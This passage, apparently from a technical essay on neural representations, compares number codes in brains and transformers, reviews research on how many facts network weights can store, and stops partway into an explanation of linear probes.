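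With one-hot digits, a weighted sum recovers n, as in 300 + 70 + 2 = 372. The ones group determines parity, and the hundreds group determines whether n is above 499. At the same noise level, picking the most active unit in each group gives practically perfect results here too, with only 30 units. But this code makes some properties harder to decode. For example, no cut-off on a weighted sum can separate multiples of 4 from other numbers. The numbers 0 and 12 are divisible by 4, while 2 and 10 are not, but both pairs use the same digits in the same places (tens 0 and 1, ones 0 and 2). For any weights, the scores of 0 and 12 therefore have the same total as the scores of 2 and 10, so no cut-off can have 0 and 12 on one side and 2 and 10 on the other.

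The circles are the most compact of the codes that tolerate noise, and the hardest to read. The best weighted sum of the six numbers is typically wrong by 180 even without noise, compared with 289 for always guessing the middle of the range. But a reader that can compute angles can recover n exactly. The circle of period 1,000 gives a rough value, the circle of period 100 corrects it to within a few units, and the circle of period 10 fixes the last digit. Each angle must be accurate to about 16 degrees, whereas the circle of period 1,000 alone would require 0.18 degrees. A larger error in any angle can shift the result by 10 or 100.

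A straight line through the largest circle separates the numbers up to 499 from the rest, so one weighted sum is enough to determine whether a number is above 499. But 0 and 999 are neighbours on the circle, so a little noise can make 0 look like a number above 499.

No cut-off on a weighted sum of the circles' coordinates can separate even numbers from odd ones. On the circle of period 10, the ten last digits sit 36 degrees apart, alternately even and odd. The five even points are evenly spaced, so they average to the centre of the circle, as do the five odd points. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average over the even digits as over the odd ones, so no cut-off can separate the two groups. The best line classifies six of the ten digits correctly. Adding the circles of period 100 and 1,000 doesn't help, because the even and odd numbers average to the centre there too.

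A component of period 2 solves the problem immediately. It is cos(πn), which equals 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, so its sign gives the parity. (The matching sine is always zero, so this adds only one number to the code.) It contains no new information, as anyone who can identify the last digit already knows whether n is odd. If θ is the angle on the circle of period 10, then

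cos(πn) = cos(5θ) = 16 cos⁵θ − 20 cos³θ + 5 cos θ.

The extra component is the result of a calculation that the reader would otherwise have to do. A transformer can do this calculation easily with five neurons in an MLP layer. Each neuron detects one odd digit on the circle by subtracting 0.9 from the appropriate weighted sum and setting negative results to zero. The layer's second matrix then adds the neurons' outputs.

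### Information that a limited reader can use

Ordinary information theory does not distinguish between the circle with the period-2 component and the circle without it, since both contain one full bit about parity. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that depends on what the reader can compute. In their example, intercepted encrypted messages in principle contain the enemy's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing.

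The measure starts with a set V of allowed readers. A reader f looks at the code x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to each possible answer y. Two definitions follow:

H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any reader in V can achieve,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for the best allowed reader, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing. The difference, I_V, is the usable information. If V contains every possible reader, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

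Without the code, there is one bit of uncertainty about a number's parity. Let V be the readers that turn a single weighted sum into a probability. Given only the circle of period 10, the best reader in V assigns a probability of one half to each answer, so the usable information is zero. Adding the period-2 component raises the usable information to one bit. If V included readers with an MLP layer, the usable information would be one bit even without that component. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can hold much total information but little usable information.

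Processing can increase the usable information about something, although it can never increase the ordinary information. Decrypting a message increases usable information, and so does computing cos(5θ). This makes precise Kirsh's idea that computation makes implicit information explicit. Xu and colleagues also show that when the allowed readers, V, are linear and make predictions with a fixed spread, the usable information, I_V, is R² multiplied by the variance of the quantity. The R² of 0.91 that Heinzerling and Inui found for birth years in Llama 2 is therefore close to a measure of usable information for one kind of weak reader.

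Anyone using the measure has to choose which readers to put in V. The right set may be different for a later layer of the network than for an analyst with a linear probe, and the same vector will then have different amounts of usable information for each.

### Mixed codes and the cost of extra cells

The digit code failed on divisibility by 4 because each of its units responds to only one digit. Units that respond to combinations of digits would solve this. Neuroscientists call such responses mixed selectivity. For example, a cell might respond only to red squares, rather than to anything red or to any square.

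Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, worked out what mixing costs. Suppose that an item has K features with n possible values each, and that every unit responds to one combination of O features. The number of units required is

D = C(K, O) × nᴼ,

where C(K, O) is the number of ways to choose O features out of K. A three-digit number has K = 3 and n = 10. Without mixing (O = 1) this gives the 30 digit units, and with full mixing (O = 3) it gives the 1,000 one-hot units. In between is a code with 300 units, each responding to a pair of digits. A weighted sum of those that respond to the last two digits can test for divisibility by 4.

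Mixing also makes a code more resistant to noise. Johnston and colleagues define the energy of a response as the sum of the squared activities. The squared distance between the two most similar patterns, divided by this energy, is 2O/K, so it is three times as large for the one-hot code as for the digit code. Suppose all three codes use the same energy, and the length of the activity pattern (the square root of the energy) is nine times the noise in each unit. By their estimate, an ideal decoder would misread the digit code about once in 300 attempts, the code of digit pairs about once in 360,000, and the one-hot code about once in ten million.

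This comparison counts only the energy of firing, but a cell also uses energy when it is silent. In a large population where few cells fire at a time, this upkeep could use at least as much energy as firing. When Johnston and colleagues included upkeep, some degree of mixing was still better as long as total energy was at least n²K² (900 in their units for three digits).

Codes also differ in the kinds of errors they produce. Someone reading a noisy one-hot code is as likely to mistake 372 for 905 as for 373. In simulations with three features of ten values each, Johnston and colleagues found that at low energy the fully mixed code had a larger average squared error than the less mixed ones. Making each unit respond to a range of neighbouring values could reduce this error, because mistakes became smaller, though more frequent. That is useful if the number is a distance, but not if it is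 a telephone number.

### Grid cells as a number system

Grid cells in rats use a code much like the circles. As a rat moves around, each cell fires at many regularly spaced places. Cells with the same spacing show where the rat is within one period of the pattern, but not which period it is in, as a clock gives the hour but not the day. Fiete and colleagues point out that this is the remainder after dividing the rat's position by the period, so several groups of cells with different periods form a residue number system.

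With whole-number periods and no noise, the remainders identify every number from 0 up to one less than the least common multiple of the periods. The least common multiple of 10, 100 and 1,000 is 1,000, so the smaller circles in the earlier example add precision but no range. Periods of 7, 11 and 13 have no common factors, so their least common multiple is their product, 1,001, and three small circles are enough for every number from 0 to 999. For example, 372 becomes (1, 9, 8), its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13.

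Addition is especially easy in this system. To add 5 to 372, a reader adds 5 to each remainder and wraps round where necessary, which gives (6, 3, 0), the code for 377. Unlike decimal addition, this never requires carrying from one position to the next. Fiete and colleagues take this as a sign that grid cells may keep a running total of the animal's movements, since each group of cells could add every movement independently.

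The drawback is that similar codes can stand for very different numbers. If noise changes the first remainder of 372 by one, the result is (2, 9, 8), which is the code for 86. Fiete and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum can't recover how far the rat has travelled when the distance is much larger than the places where a single cell fires. They describe a network that can recover it by starting from a high guess, working out the remainders that the guess would produce, and lowering the guess until the remainders match the input. But the guess is a single magnitude, so storing it precisely over a long range would take many cells.

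Other parts of the brain may not need the distance. They could use the pattern as a label for the place, which would be enough to recognise a spot but not to plan a straight route home. Rats can find their way home after wandering within about two metres, but over such short distances the grid code still closely reflects real distance. It is unknown whether they can do this over distances much longer than the grid code's periods.

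The code is excellent if capacity is all that matters. Fiete and colleagues calculate that twelve groups with periods between 30 and 74 centimetres could cover two kilometres in each direction at a resolution of 6 centimetres, using about 50,000 cells. A code with separate cells for each place would need around ten billion. These figures allow for noise, which can shorten the range drastically. In another of their examples, periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres produce no exact repeat for more than 23 metres, but a decoder accurate only to within 1 centimetre cannot distinguish the starting point from a place 108 centimetres away.

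### Accuracy, time and large errors

The early visual system makes surprisingly little use of anything like grid codes, given how accurate they are. Most of its cells have a single preferred value, such as one orientation of an edge. Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues suggest in *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* that the reason is speed. They distinguish local errors, which land near the true value, from catastrophic errors, which land far away. Fisher information, the usual measure of a code's accuracy, accounts only for local errors.

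With periodic cells, each group suggests several possible values, and the reader chooses the value on which the groups agree best. Noise shifts each group's suggestions slightly. If the shift is large enough, the groups agree better somewhere else, and the estimate jumps. Let δ* be the largest disagreement between two groups that still leaves the true value as the best match. Lenninger and colleagues show that the reader must collect spikes for at least

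T = c × (1/J₁ + 1/J₂) / δ*²,

where J₁ and J₂ are the Fisher information that the two groups supply per unit of time, and c depends on how many catastrophic errors are acceptable. Halving δ* makes the reader wait four times as long.

They then simulated populations of 600 cells and measured how long each took to get rid of catastrophic errors. Populations with higher Fisher information generally took longer. The difference grew when the cells had to encode two quantities at once, and grew again when every cell also fired at random about twice a second. With both complications, only populations whose cells had a single peak, or nearly so, got rid of these errors within 40 milliseconds. In one comparison, the periodic population already had a lower average error than the single-peaked one but still made occasional errors across the whole range. An animal that has to react quickly might therefore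 do better with the less accurate single-peaked code.

A code can also be highly accurate without the regular structure of grid cells. In *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons*, Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues (2022) connected a large layer of cells with simple, single-peaked responses to a much smaller layer through random weights. The cells in the small layer responded to the input in complex, irregular ways. Yet the error of an ideal decoder fell exponentially as the small layer grew, whereas with simple responses it typically falls only with the square root of the number of cells.

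As the input changes, the activity of the small layer traces a curve. A longer, more twisted curve separates neighbouring inputs better, but different stretches of it pass close to each other, so noise can move the estimate from one stretch to another. The best arrangement balances these large errors against small, local ones, and Blanco Malerba and colleagues achieve this by widening the responses in the first layer. Their result shows that a network can have a compact and accurate code without any pattern that a person would recognise, although an ideal decoder may need far more computation than a weighted sum.

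### Whether training favours readable codes

A transformer has no random firing to average out, and running it for longer doesn't give a better reading. The results about brains therefore don't settle which codes an artificial network will learn, and there are arguments in both directions.

One argument is that the parts of a network can learn together only if they can decode one another's outputs, because training adjusts all the layers at the same time. If every small adjustment to an early layer scrambled the format of its output, the later layers would have to keep relearning how to decode it. Training should therefore favor formats that are easy to decode and change little. Programmers also often use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training and should discourage codes that fail when one element is missing.

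The reply is that optimisation favours dense compression. Brains need spare capacity to survive blows and parasites, which may be why an electrode in the right region of a brain can have a predictable effect. Artificial networks face fewer such demands, so they may be more like the shortest possible program for a task, in which every line serves several purposes and changing one thing requires redesigning the rest.

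If legibility matters most, weighted sums should be enough to recover the values that later layers need. The same sums should work for many different facts and in several neighbouring layers, and small changes should do little harm. If compression matters most, reading a value should take a complicated computation fitted to a narrow group of facts, and small changes should affect many unrelated answers.

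The comparison with the shortest program seems too strong. Training rewards correct predictions, not small files, and the programmer fixes the number of weights in advance. Compression helps only when there is more to learn than the weights can easily hold, though this is probably true of a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

The argument from legibility is limited in a different way, because later layers receive the activations of earlier layers, not their weights. The need for a shared format therefore applies only to activations, and an early layer can store a fact in its weights in any form that produces the right output. Both arguments could be correct if dense, tangled weights produce activations that are easy to read. The birth years that Heinzerling and Inui read from Llama 2 would be consistent with this.

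Activations that later layers can easily decode may still mean nothing to a person looking at them. Suppose someone multiplied the thirty digit units by a random rotation matrix, so that each new unit mixed all thirty old ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that a rotation leaves the distances between patterns unchanged, and that a decoder can compensate by applying the inverse. The next layer could include that inverse in its own weights without extra computation, but a person looking at the units one by one could no longer find a 3, a 7 or a 2.

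A linear probe would work despite the rotation if the analyst had labelled examples and had thought to test for the right property. But it could still miss information that the network uses. For example, a linear probe for parity finds no usable information on the circle of period 10, while the next MLP layer can compute parity with five neurons.

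## How many facts weights can hold: proofs and synthetic experiments

The digit units and the circles represent one number at a time, but a language model has to store many facts in the same weights. Some researchers have proved limits on how many facts fit, and others have trained small networks on invented facts and measured how much the networks retained. The proofs also describe what a matrix full of facts looks like, which matters for reading facts from the weights.

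### The simplest associative memory

The two-number store that held the birth years of Popper and Nina Foch was a very small associative memory. The general version works with vectors. Fact i has a key vector kᵢ, which might stand for a person, and a value vector vᵢ, which might stand for a year. Their outer product, vᵢkᵢᵀ, is a grid that contains every number in vᵢ multiplied by every number in kᵢ. The memory is a single matrix, the sum of these grids for all F facts:

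W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ.

To read fact j, the network multiplies W by the key kⱼ. Each grid in the sum then contributes its own value vector, scaled by how much its key overlaps with kⱼ. If every key has length 1, the result is

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + the sum of (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ over all the other facts i.

The first term is the right value and the rest is interference. There is no interference when the keys are at right angles to each other, as with Popper and Foch. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions, so a memory of this kind can hold at most d facts.

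To hold more, the keys have to overlap. Suppose that all the keys and values are random vectors of length 1. The product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d in size and is as often negative as positive. The interference is therefore a sum of nearly F vectors of length 1/√d pointing in random directions, and its total length is about √(F/d). To choose an answer, the reader gives each candidate a score, the product of the candidate's vector with Wkⱼ. Since the interference points in a random direction relative to any one candidate, only about 1/√d of its length affects that candidate's score. The noise in the score is

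√(F/d) × 1/√d = √F/d.

With d = 1,000 and F = 10,000, the matrix has a million weights. The interference has a length of about 3.2, compared with 1 for the right value, so the output vector points more than 70 degrees away from the right value and would look mostly like noise to someone who read it directly. But the noise in each score is only about 0.1. The right answer scores about 1, while the 9,999 wrong answers score about 0 and the highest of them typically reaches only 0.4, so the right answer almost always scores highest. If the same matrix held 100,000 facts, the noise in each score would be 0.32, the highest wrong answer would typically score about 1.4, and the matrix would usually return a wrong answer.

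This memory works only because the reader has a list of possible answers, which for a language model is its vocabulary. Without a list, the sum could include only about ten facts before the interference exceeded a tenth of the length of the right value. A more carefully chosen W can return up to d arbitrary values exactly, but d is only 1,000 here. An ant that has to remember a distance is closer to the case without a list, unless it uses a list of distances in small steps.

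Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved the general result in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*: with random vectors, the number of facts W can hold grows in proportion to d², the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. They also point out that one step of training on a simple objective produces this same matrix.

Their proof assumes that every key has a different value, which is not true of birth years. Suppose the 10,000 people share only 100 years. The score of each wrong year now includes the overlaps between kⱼ and the keys of all 100 people born in that year, which raises the noise to about 0.33. By a rough calculation, the memory would return a wrong year about a third of the time. Nichani and colleagues note that when values repeat, the capacity of this simple memory can fall to about d.

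### A limit from counting

No arrangement of weights can store more facts than it has different states. If each of F keys can have any of M values, there are M^F possible sets of facts. A network with B bits of weights has 2^B possible settings and needs a different one for each set, so

B ≥ F log₂ M.

For 10,000 facts with 10,000 possible values, this comes to about 133,000 bits. If every weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as the number of keys times the logarithm of the number of values. The million-weight matrix stores only about 0.13 bits per weight, which is wasteful by this standard.

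The argument requires the facts to be random. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) explain in *Physics of Language Models* that no such limit exists for one fixed set of facts, because a designer could build that set into the program and use no weights.

The limit holds even for published results showing that a network can memorise N labels with only about √N parameters. Nichani and colleagues point out that each of those parameters needs about √N bits of precision, so a million labels would take about a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, or about a million bits in total. A language model's weights normally have sixteen bits or fewer, and training cannot find such solutions when precision is limited. Even if it could, a weight with a thousand meaningful bits would be an extremely compact code, and the network would need many steps of calculation to extract a single fact.

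### Building MLP layers that store facts

Nichani and colleagues also designed an MLP layer that comes much closer to the limit. They fill its first matrix with random numbers, so that each neuron responds to a random mixture of the features of a key. The row of the second matrix that belongs to a neuron is a sum over all the facts, in which each value vector gets a weight that depends on how that neuron responds to the fact's key. When the layer is wide enough, its output for kⱼ is close to

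the sum of (kᵢ · kⱼ)ᵖ vᵢ over all facts i.

The only difference from the simple memory is the power p. In a thousand dimensions, two random keys typically overlap by about 0.03. Squaring reduces this to 0.001, while the overlap of kⱼ with itself stays at 1, so interference is much lower. A layer with m neurons can hold a number of facts roughly proportional to m × d, with every neuron contributing to every fact.

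Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, start from a precise definition of storage. A layer g stores a set of facts if, for every key i, the right value beats every other value j:

g(kᵢ) · v_right > g(kᵢ) · vⱼ.

Under this definition, an output can select the right value without resembling it. In the paper's example, two value vectors lie on the same line, the first at 1 and the second at 2. An output of 1 gives them scores of 1 and 2, which selects the second. To select the first, the layer must output something like −1, which gives scores of −1 and −2. An analyst who searched the layer's output for a copy of the first value would find a vector pointing in the opposite direction.

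Their construction uses an encoder that maps each key to a short, compressed version of its value, and a linear decoder that expands it again. For some sets of value vectors, the number of parameters grows no faster than the counting limit requires. In their tests, the construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the layer designed by Nichani and colleagues. They also found that the arrangement of the value vectors strongly affects how large a layer has to be. A single measure of how easily the values can be told apart predicted the required size with an R² above 0.97, for both constructed and trained layers.

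Some of the same researchers published a simpler construction in July 2026. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a layer of the form

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. A and G are random, and B is the outer-product memory again, with Ak ⊙ Gk in place of each key k. The effect is roughly to square the overlaps between keys. For random keys and values, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

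1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. The 1 comes from the fact itself and the other term from interference, so the layer can add facts until the second term approaches 1. This matches the counting limit, apart from a constant factor. The best version of the construction needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues for the same number of facts. Trained layers still do better. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the Stanford group's own summary, puts the remaining gap at a factor of 6 to 10.

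The title of the July paper refers to a theorem that any MLP layer is exactly an associative memory for a set of examples, once the formula corrects for correlations between the layer's neurons. The theorem is true, but it is weaker evidence about stored facts than it seems, because its "values" are whatever the layer outputs for the chosen examples. Almost any large enough set of examples will do, including examples unrelated to what the network learned, so an analyst could rewrite the same layer as a memory of any of many different lists of examples.

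A layer that stores facts reliably in isolation may still fail inside a transformer, because attention supplies a slightly noisy version of the key. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing a trained fact-storing layer behind an attention block that had to pick one key out of a string of junk tokens. The layer became reliable only when the right answers scored clearly higher than the wrong ones. A network that uses its memory this way therefore can't store as many facts as the theoretical limit allows.

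The same researchers also changed facts in one-layer transformers by replacing the whole MLP layer with a new one that stored the revised list. When they changed a tenth of the facts, this worked almost perfectly, while the best methods for adjusting the existing weights scored as low as 30 per cent. Replacing the whole layer makes sense for a memory in which every weight helps store many facts, whereas a printed table could be corrected one entry at a time.

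### Attention and embeddings as stores

Attention heads can store facts too. Nichani and colleagues describe a transformer with no MLP layers, in which the attention heads act as associative memories. The subject, say "Popper", retrieves a mixture of every answer known about him, and the relation "born in" retrieves a mixture of every possible answer to that question. The answer in both mixtures scores highest. This works only if different relations have no answers in common. Popper died in 1994, and other people were born that year, so 1994 would also be in both mixtures and would score as high as his birth year.

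In small one-layer transformers trained on random facts, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. Attention and MLP parameters could substitute for each other, as long as the attention block was large enough to pick out the subject and the relation. An analyst therefore can't tell from a network's storage capacity which part to search.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, put the facts in the embedding table. Each subject's row is the sum of one vector per fact, such as a birthplace vector, an occupation vector and a language vector. The MLP uses the relation in the question to select the matching part of the row and suppress the rest, and it stores no facts about individual subjects. With N subjects and R relations, an embedding dimension proportional to R log N is enough.

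The researchers proved that such a network exists and then checked whether training finds it. In small transformers trained on random facts, the learned rows were close to sums of this kind. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new rows built for a completely different set of facts. Without further training, the MLP produced the correct answers for the new facts, which it could not have done if it had contained the original ones.

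In such a network, facts about a subject are close to being explicit in the weights. An analyst who knew the vectors for birthplaces could look up the subject's row and find its birthplace with a few weighted sums. But each subject in these experiments is a single token, unlike "Karl Popper". Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for names of several tokens, the same structure might appear in a real model's middle layers instead. It would then be in the activations, not the weights. Heinzerling and Inui read birth years from Llama 2 a third of the way up the network, which would fit this suggestion.

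Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out what a transformer needs to answer questions about facts that are only implied. For example, the answer to "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" is implied once the network has stored who everyone's wife and mother are. To answer in one pass, their transformer needs either an MLP that looks up one step after another, with a width proportional to the number of stored facts, or subject rows that already contain the answers to every chain of questions. With ten relations and chains of three steps, each row would have to contain a thousand answers. If the network can write down the intermediate answer before continuing, the small memory is enough. Kirsh's point was that computation makes implicit information explicit, and here that computation requires a measurable amount of width, vector length or extra steps.

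### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much trained transformers store. They invented up to twenty million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and turned these details into short biographies in English. The employer determined the city where the person worked. Each person's details, excluding the name, contained about 47.6 bits of information. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with between one million and half a billion parameters, presenting each fact 1,000 times.

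A model may be partly right or unsure, so counting correct answers would miss some of what it has learned. They instead used the model's loss, the average number of bits of surprise at the true text. For N people, the amount learned is approximately

N × (log₂ N₀ − L_name) + N × (log₂ S₀ − L_details).

N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details, and the two Ls are the losses in bits. A model that guesses the details at random has a loss of log₂ S₀, so the details add nothing to the total. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the capacity.

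The best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the models had seen each fact only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Removing all the MLP layers made no difference to capacity after 1,000 exposures but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

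They also rounded the weights after training. Cutting them from sixteen bits to eight barely reduced the capacity, but cutting them to four reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The finest digits of each weight therefore held almost none of the facts. A sixteen-bit weight could in principle hold the number 1902 by itself, but the networks stored only two bits per parameter on average. At that rate, a birth year drawn evenly from a century takes up the capacity of three or four weights, and in superposition it would be spread over many more.

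Morris and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using GPT-style models and random sequences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes their finding that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then begin to generalise. Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits may come from the data, since a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and names that span several tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the size of models with unpublished parameter counts from the facts they know.

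### Exponential capacity and the embedding table

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University reported a result that looks very different. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, they generated random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each entity and each relation. The network was given the first two tokens and had to produce the third. For each of eleven sets, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact, testing many training settings and allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data.

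The required dimension d, the length of the residual-stream vector, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N. Their best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

and statistical tests rejected the alternatives they tried, including a power law. In other words, the number of facts grows exponentially with the dimension. The attention and MLP weights number 12d² + 15d, so their growth is far slower than the counting limit seems to allow. The largest set needed a dimension of only 19, which gives 4,617 such weights for about 700,000 bits of facts, or 152 bits per weight. Even if each weight had 32 bits and used all of them, these weights could hold only about a fifth of the information.

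The rest must be in the embedding table, which the headline result leaves out. The experiment gives every entity its own token, so adding facts also adds rows. At the largest size, the table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, about 99 per cent of the parameters. Counting the table's parameters lowers the capacity to 2.18 bits per parameter. The table's length grows with N and its width with log N, so the total number of parameters grows with N log N, as the counting limit requires.

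As a check, Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities and relations, which changed the size of the table. The table below shows the results for two extreme cases and two from the main experiment. The parameter counts and ratios follow from the paper's formulas and measured dimensions.

| Facts | Entities × relations | Dimension | Embedding weights | Other weights | Bits per parameter |
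|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 260 × 3 | 9 | 2,367 | 1,107 | 1.80 |
| 49,920 | 16,640 × 3 | 19 | 316,217 | 4,617 | 2.18 |
| 9,216 | 9,216 × 1 | 6 | 55,302 | 522 | 2.17 |
| 9,216 | 96 × 96 | 45 | 8,640 | 24,975 | 1.81 |

With fewer entities, the table is smaller and the network needs more weights outside it. The number of these other weights rises from about 500 to about 25,000, while capacity stays near 2 bits per parameter. Capacity per parameter also stays about the same as the network gets deeper. At a fixed dimension of 8, going from one layer to sixteen raised the largest set a network could learn from 730 facts to 4,850, and by the same count both networks hold about 2 bits per parameter.

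The paper suggests that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates indicated. This does not follow from the exponential curve, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary and learning about another person does not add a row to its embedding table. The new facts have to go into weights already in use, as in the experiment with 96 entities.

Some model designs can also store more than two bits per parameter. The newer OLMo-3 design learned 6,240 facts with a dimension of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed about 14. OLMo-3 therefore stored at least 2.7 bits per parameter, even if it uses separate tables for input and output. Most of these measurements fall between two and four bits per parameter, depending on the design, the training and the data.

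### Writing the weights by hand

If researchers understood how trained networks store facts, they should be able to write the weights themselves. In 2026 one group tried this on a small network and challenged others to do better. The network takes two tokens and must output the label randomly assigned to that pair. It consists of little more than an embedding table for each position, one set of neurons and an output matrix.

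Their method assigns several neurons to each label, and different labels share some of them. It then sets each input weight to −1, 0 or 1 so that all of a label's neurons are off whenever that label is correct. Every active neuron subtracts from the scores of its labels. The correct label therefore scores zero, and a wrong one scores below zero unless all its neurons also happen to be off.

At 90 per cent accuracy, trained networks held about 9.7 times as many facts as handwritten ones, although the number grew with network size at almost the same rate in both. When every answer had to be right, the gap was wider and grew with network size, reaching a factor of about 27. Fully trained networks held about 3.5 times as many facts as hybrid networks, in which the researchers wrote the input weights by hand and trained only the output weights. An adaptation of the construction by Dugan and colleagues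 did better than the hybrids in early tests, but still fell well short of fully trained networks.

According to early results, AI agents then found handwritten solutions to the challenge that hold about as many facts as trained networks. These solutions would match trained networks' capacity without explaining how trained networks store facts, since two networks can hold the same number of facts in different ways. In the original attempt, the handwritten network marked the right label by switching its neurons off, whereas trained networks seemed to use patterns of active neurons. The agents have since begun looking for solutions whose weights and activity also resemble those of trained networks.

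With slightly more neurons, a network can store its facts in a readable form. If there is one neuron for each possible first token, plus one extra, the first token can switch off every neuron but its own. The weight from the second token to that neuron is the number of the right label plus one. To find the label for a pair, an analyst goes to the first token's neuron, reads the weight from the second token and subtracts one. The weights are a literal lookup table, and the network stores every possible pair without error. Its designers doubt that training would ever produce it.

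However, training can find a less tangled solution than full superposition. *Computation in Superposition* describes a small network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The network partly used the superposed scheme the researchers had predicted, but some of its neurons followed a different strategy. In its pure form, that strategy needs only two neurons for any number of pairs. It could, for example, give each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, so that a valid pair adds up to zero. Each name's weight would then be a readable code number, though telling many names apart would require very precise weights.

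### From random facts to real knowledge

Random facts make good test material because the network cannot predict them. If it gives the right answer, the information must have come from training, and the experimenter knows exactly how many bits that information contains. Real facts are often partly predictable. A person called Giovanni Rossi was probably born in Italy, and someone who published a book in 1934 was not born in 1930. A network that has learned such regularities needs fewer bits for each fact, and it may not store some facts at all because it can infer them.

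Basareh and colleagues saw a simple form of this. In some of their sets, every relation was symmetric, so that if a was a sibling of b, then b was a sibling of a. In others, one relation combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, networks needed a smaller dimension for these sets than for random ones, but only after a thorough search over training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, networks needed as large a dimension as for random sets. A network may therefore store a fact separately even though it could have derived it from others.

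Nichani and colleagues prove that a network with too few bits to store every fact does best by keeping the ones it needs most often, so rare facts are lost first. Junk in the training data also reduces capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when junk made up seven-eighths of the training text, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The capacity of 2 bits per parameter therefore applies to facts repeated often in clean text, and a language model trained on the open internet probably stores much less about a minor historical figure.

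### Why a full memory is hard to read

All these measurements come from running the network and checking its answers. They prove that the weights contain the information, but they give no bound on the work needed to extract it any other way.

A network can store facts but have trouble using them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models stored nearly the same number of bits whether each person's biography always had the same wording or the wording varied. But their earlier work had found that models trained on uniform wording could memorise the facts word for word and still be almost unable to use them for anything else, such as answering questions. Models trained on varied wording could answer the questions.

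An outside analyst would also find it hard to read facts from the million-weight matrix, because each weight is a sum of 10,000 products, one from each fact. A typical weight is about 0.1 in size, and a single fact contributes about 0.001 to it, or one per cent. No weight stores only Popper's birth year, and removing that fact would mean changing all million weights slightly.

Someone who has Popper's key can still read his year with one multiplication and a comparison against the list of values. The matrix alone is not enough. It has only one million numbers, while the 10,000 keys and values contain twenty million, so many different collections of facts produce exactly the same weights. In a language model, the earlier layers compute the key while processing the question. The simplest way to get the key is to run those layers, which is already much of the computation needed to get the answer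 from the model.

Following the weights that affect an answer does not solve this. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of transformers, examines a one-layer model in which the score of every possible next token is the sum of three contributions, one directly from the current token, one from attention and one from the MLP. Even with this complete account of how the model finished the word "acetylcholine", it was unclear which weights were useful and which only added tolerable noise. Similarly, when the outer-product memory returns Popper's year, the other 9,999 unrelated facts all contribute to the scores.

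## How language models represent numbers: evidence from probes

Numbers written in the text are an easier case than Popper's birth year, because an analyst doesn't have to compute a key. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the token for 372 selects one row of the embedding table. An analyst can find that row in the file without running the model. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the row has 4,096 numbers.

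An analyst can use the address to find the row for 372, but the row's contents might still be arbitrary values that later layers have learned to recognise. If the rows follow a rule, an analyst who works it out from some of them should be able to identify the others without their labels.

The rows of the embedding matrix are weights, but anything a probe reads from later layers is an activation. Llama 3 has no single row for any number above 999. Models that split numbers into single digits have no row for 372 either, so its value as a whole can appear only in their activations.

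### Training and testing a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. To find out whether the vectors for numbers contain the last digit, an analyst labels each vector with its number's last digit, trains the probe on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A linear probe gives each possible digit a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and picks the digit with the highest score.

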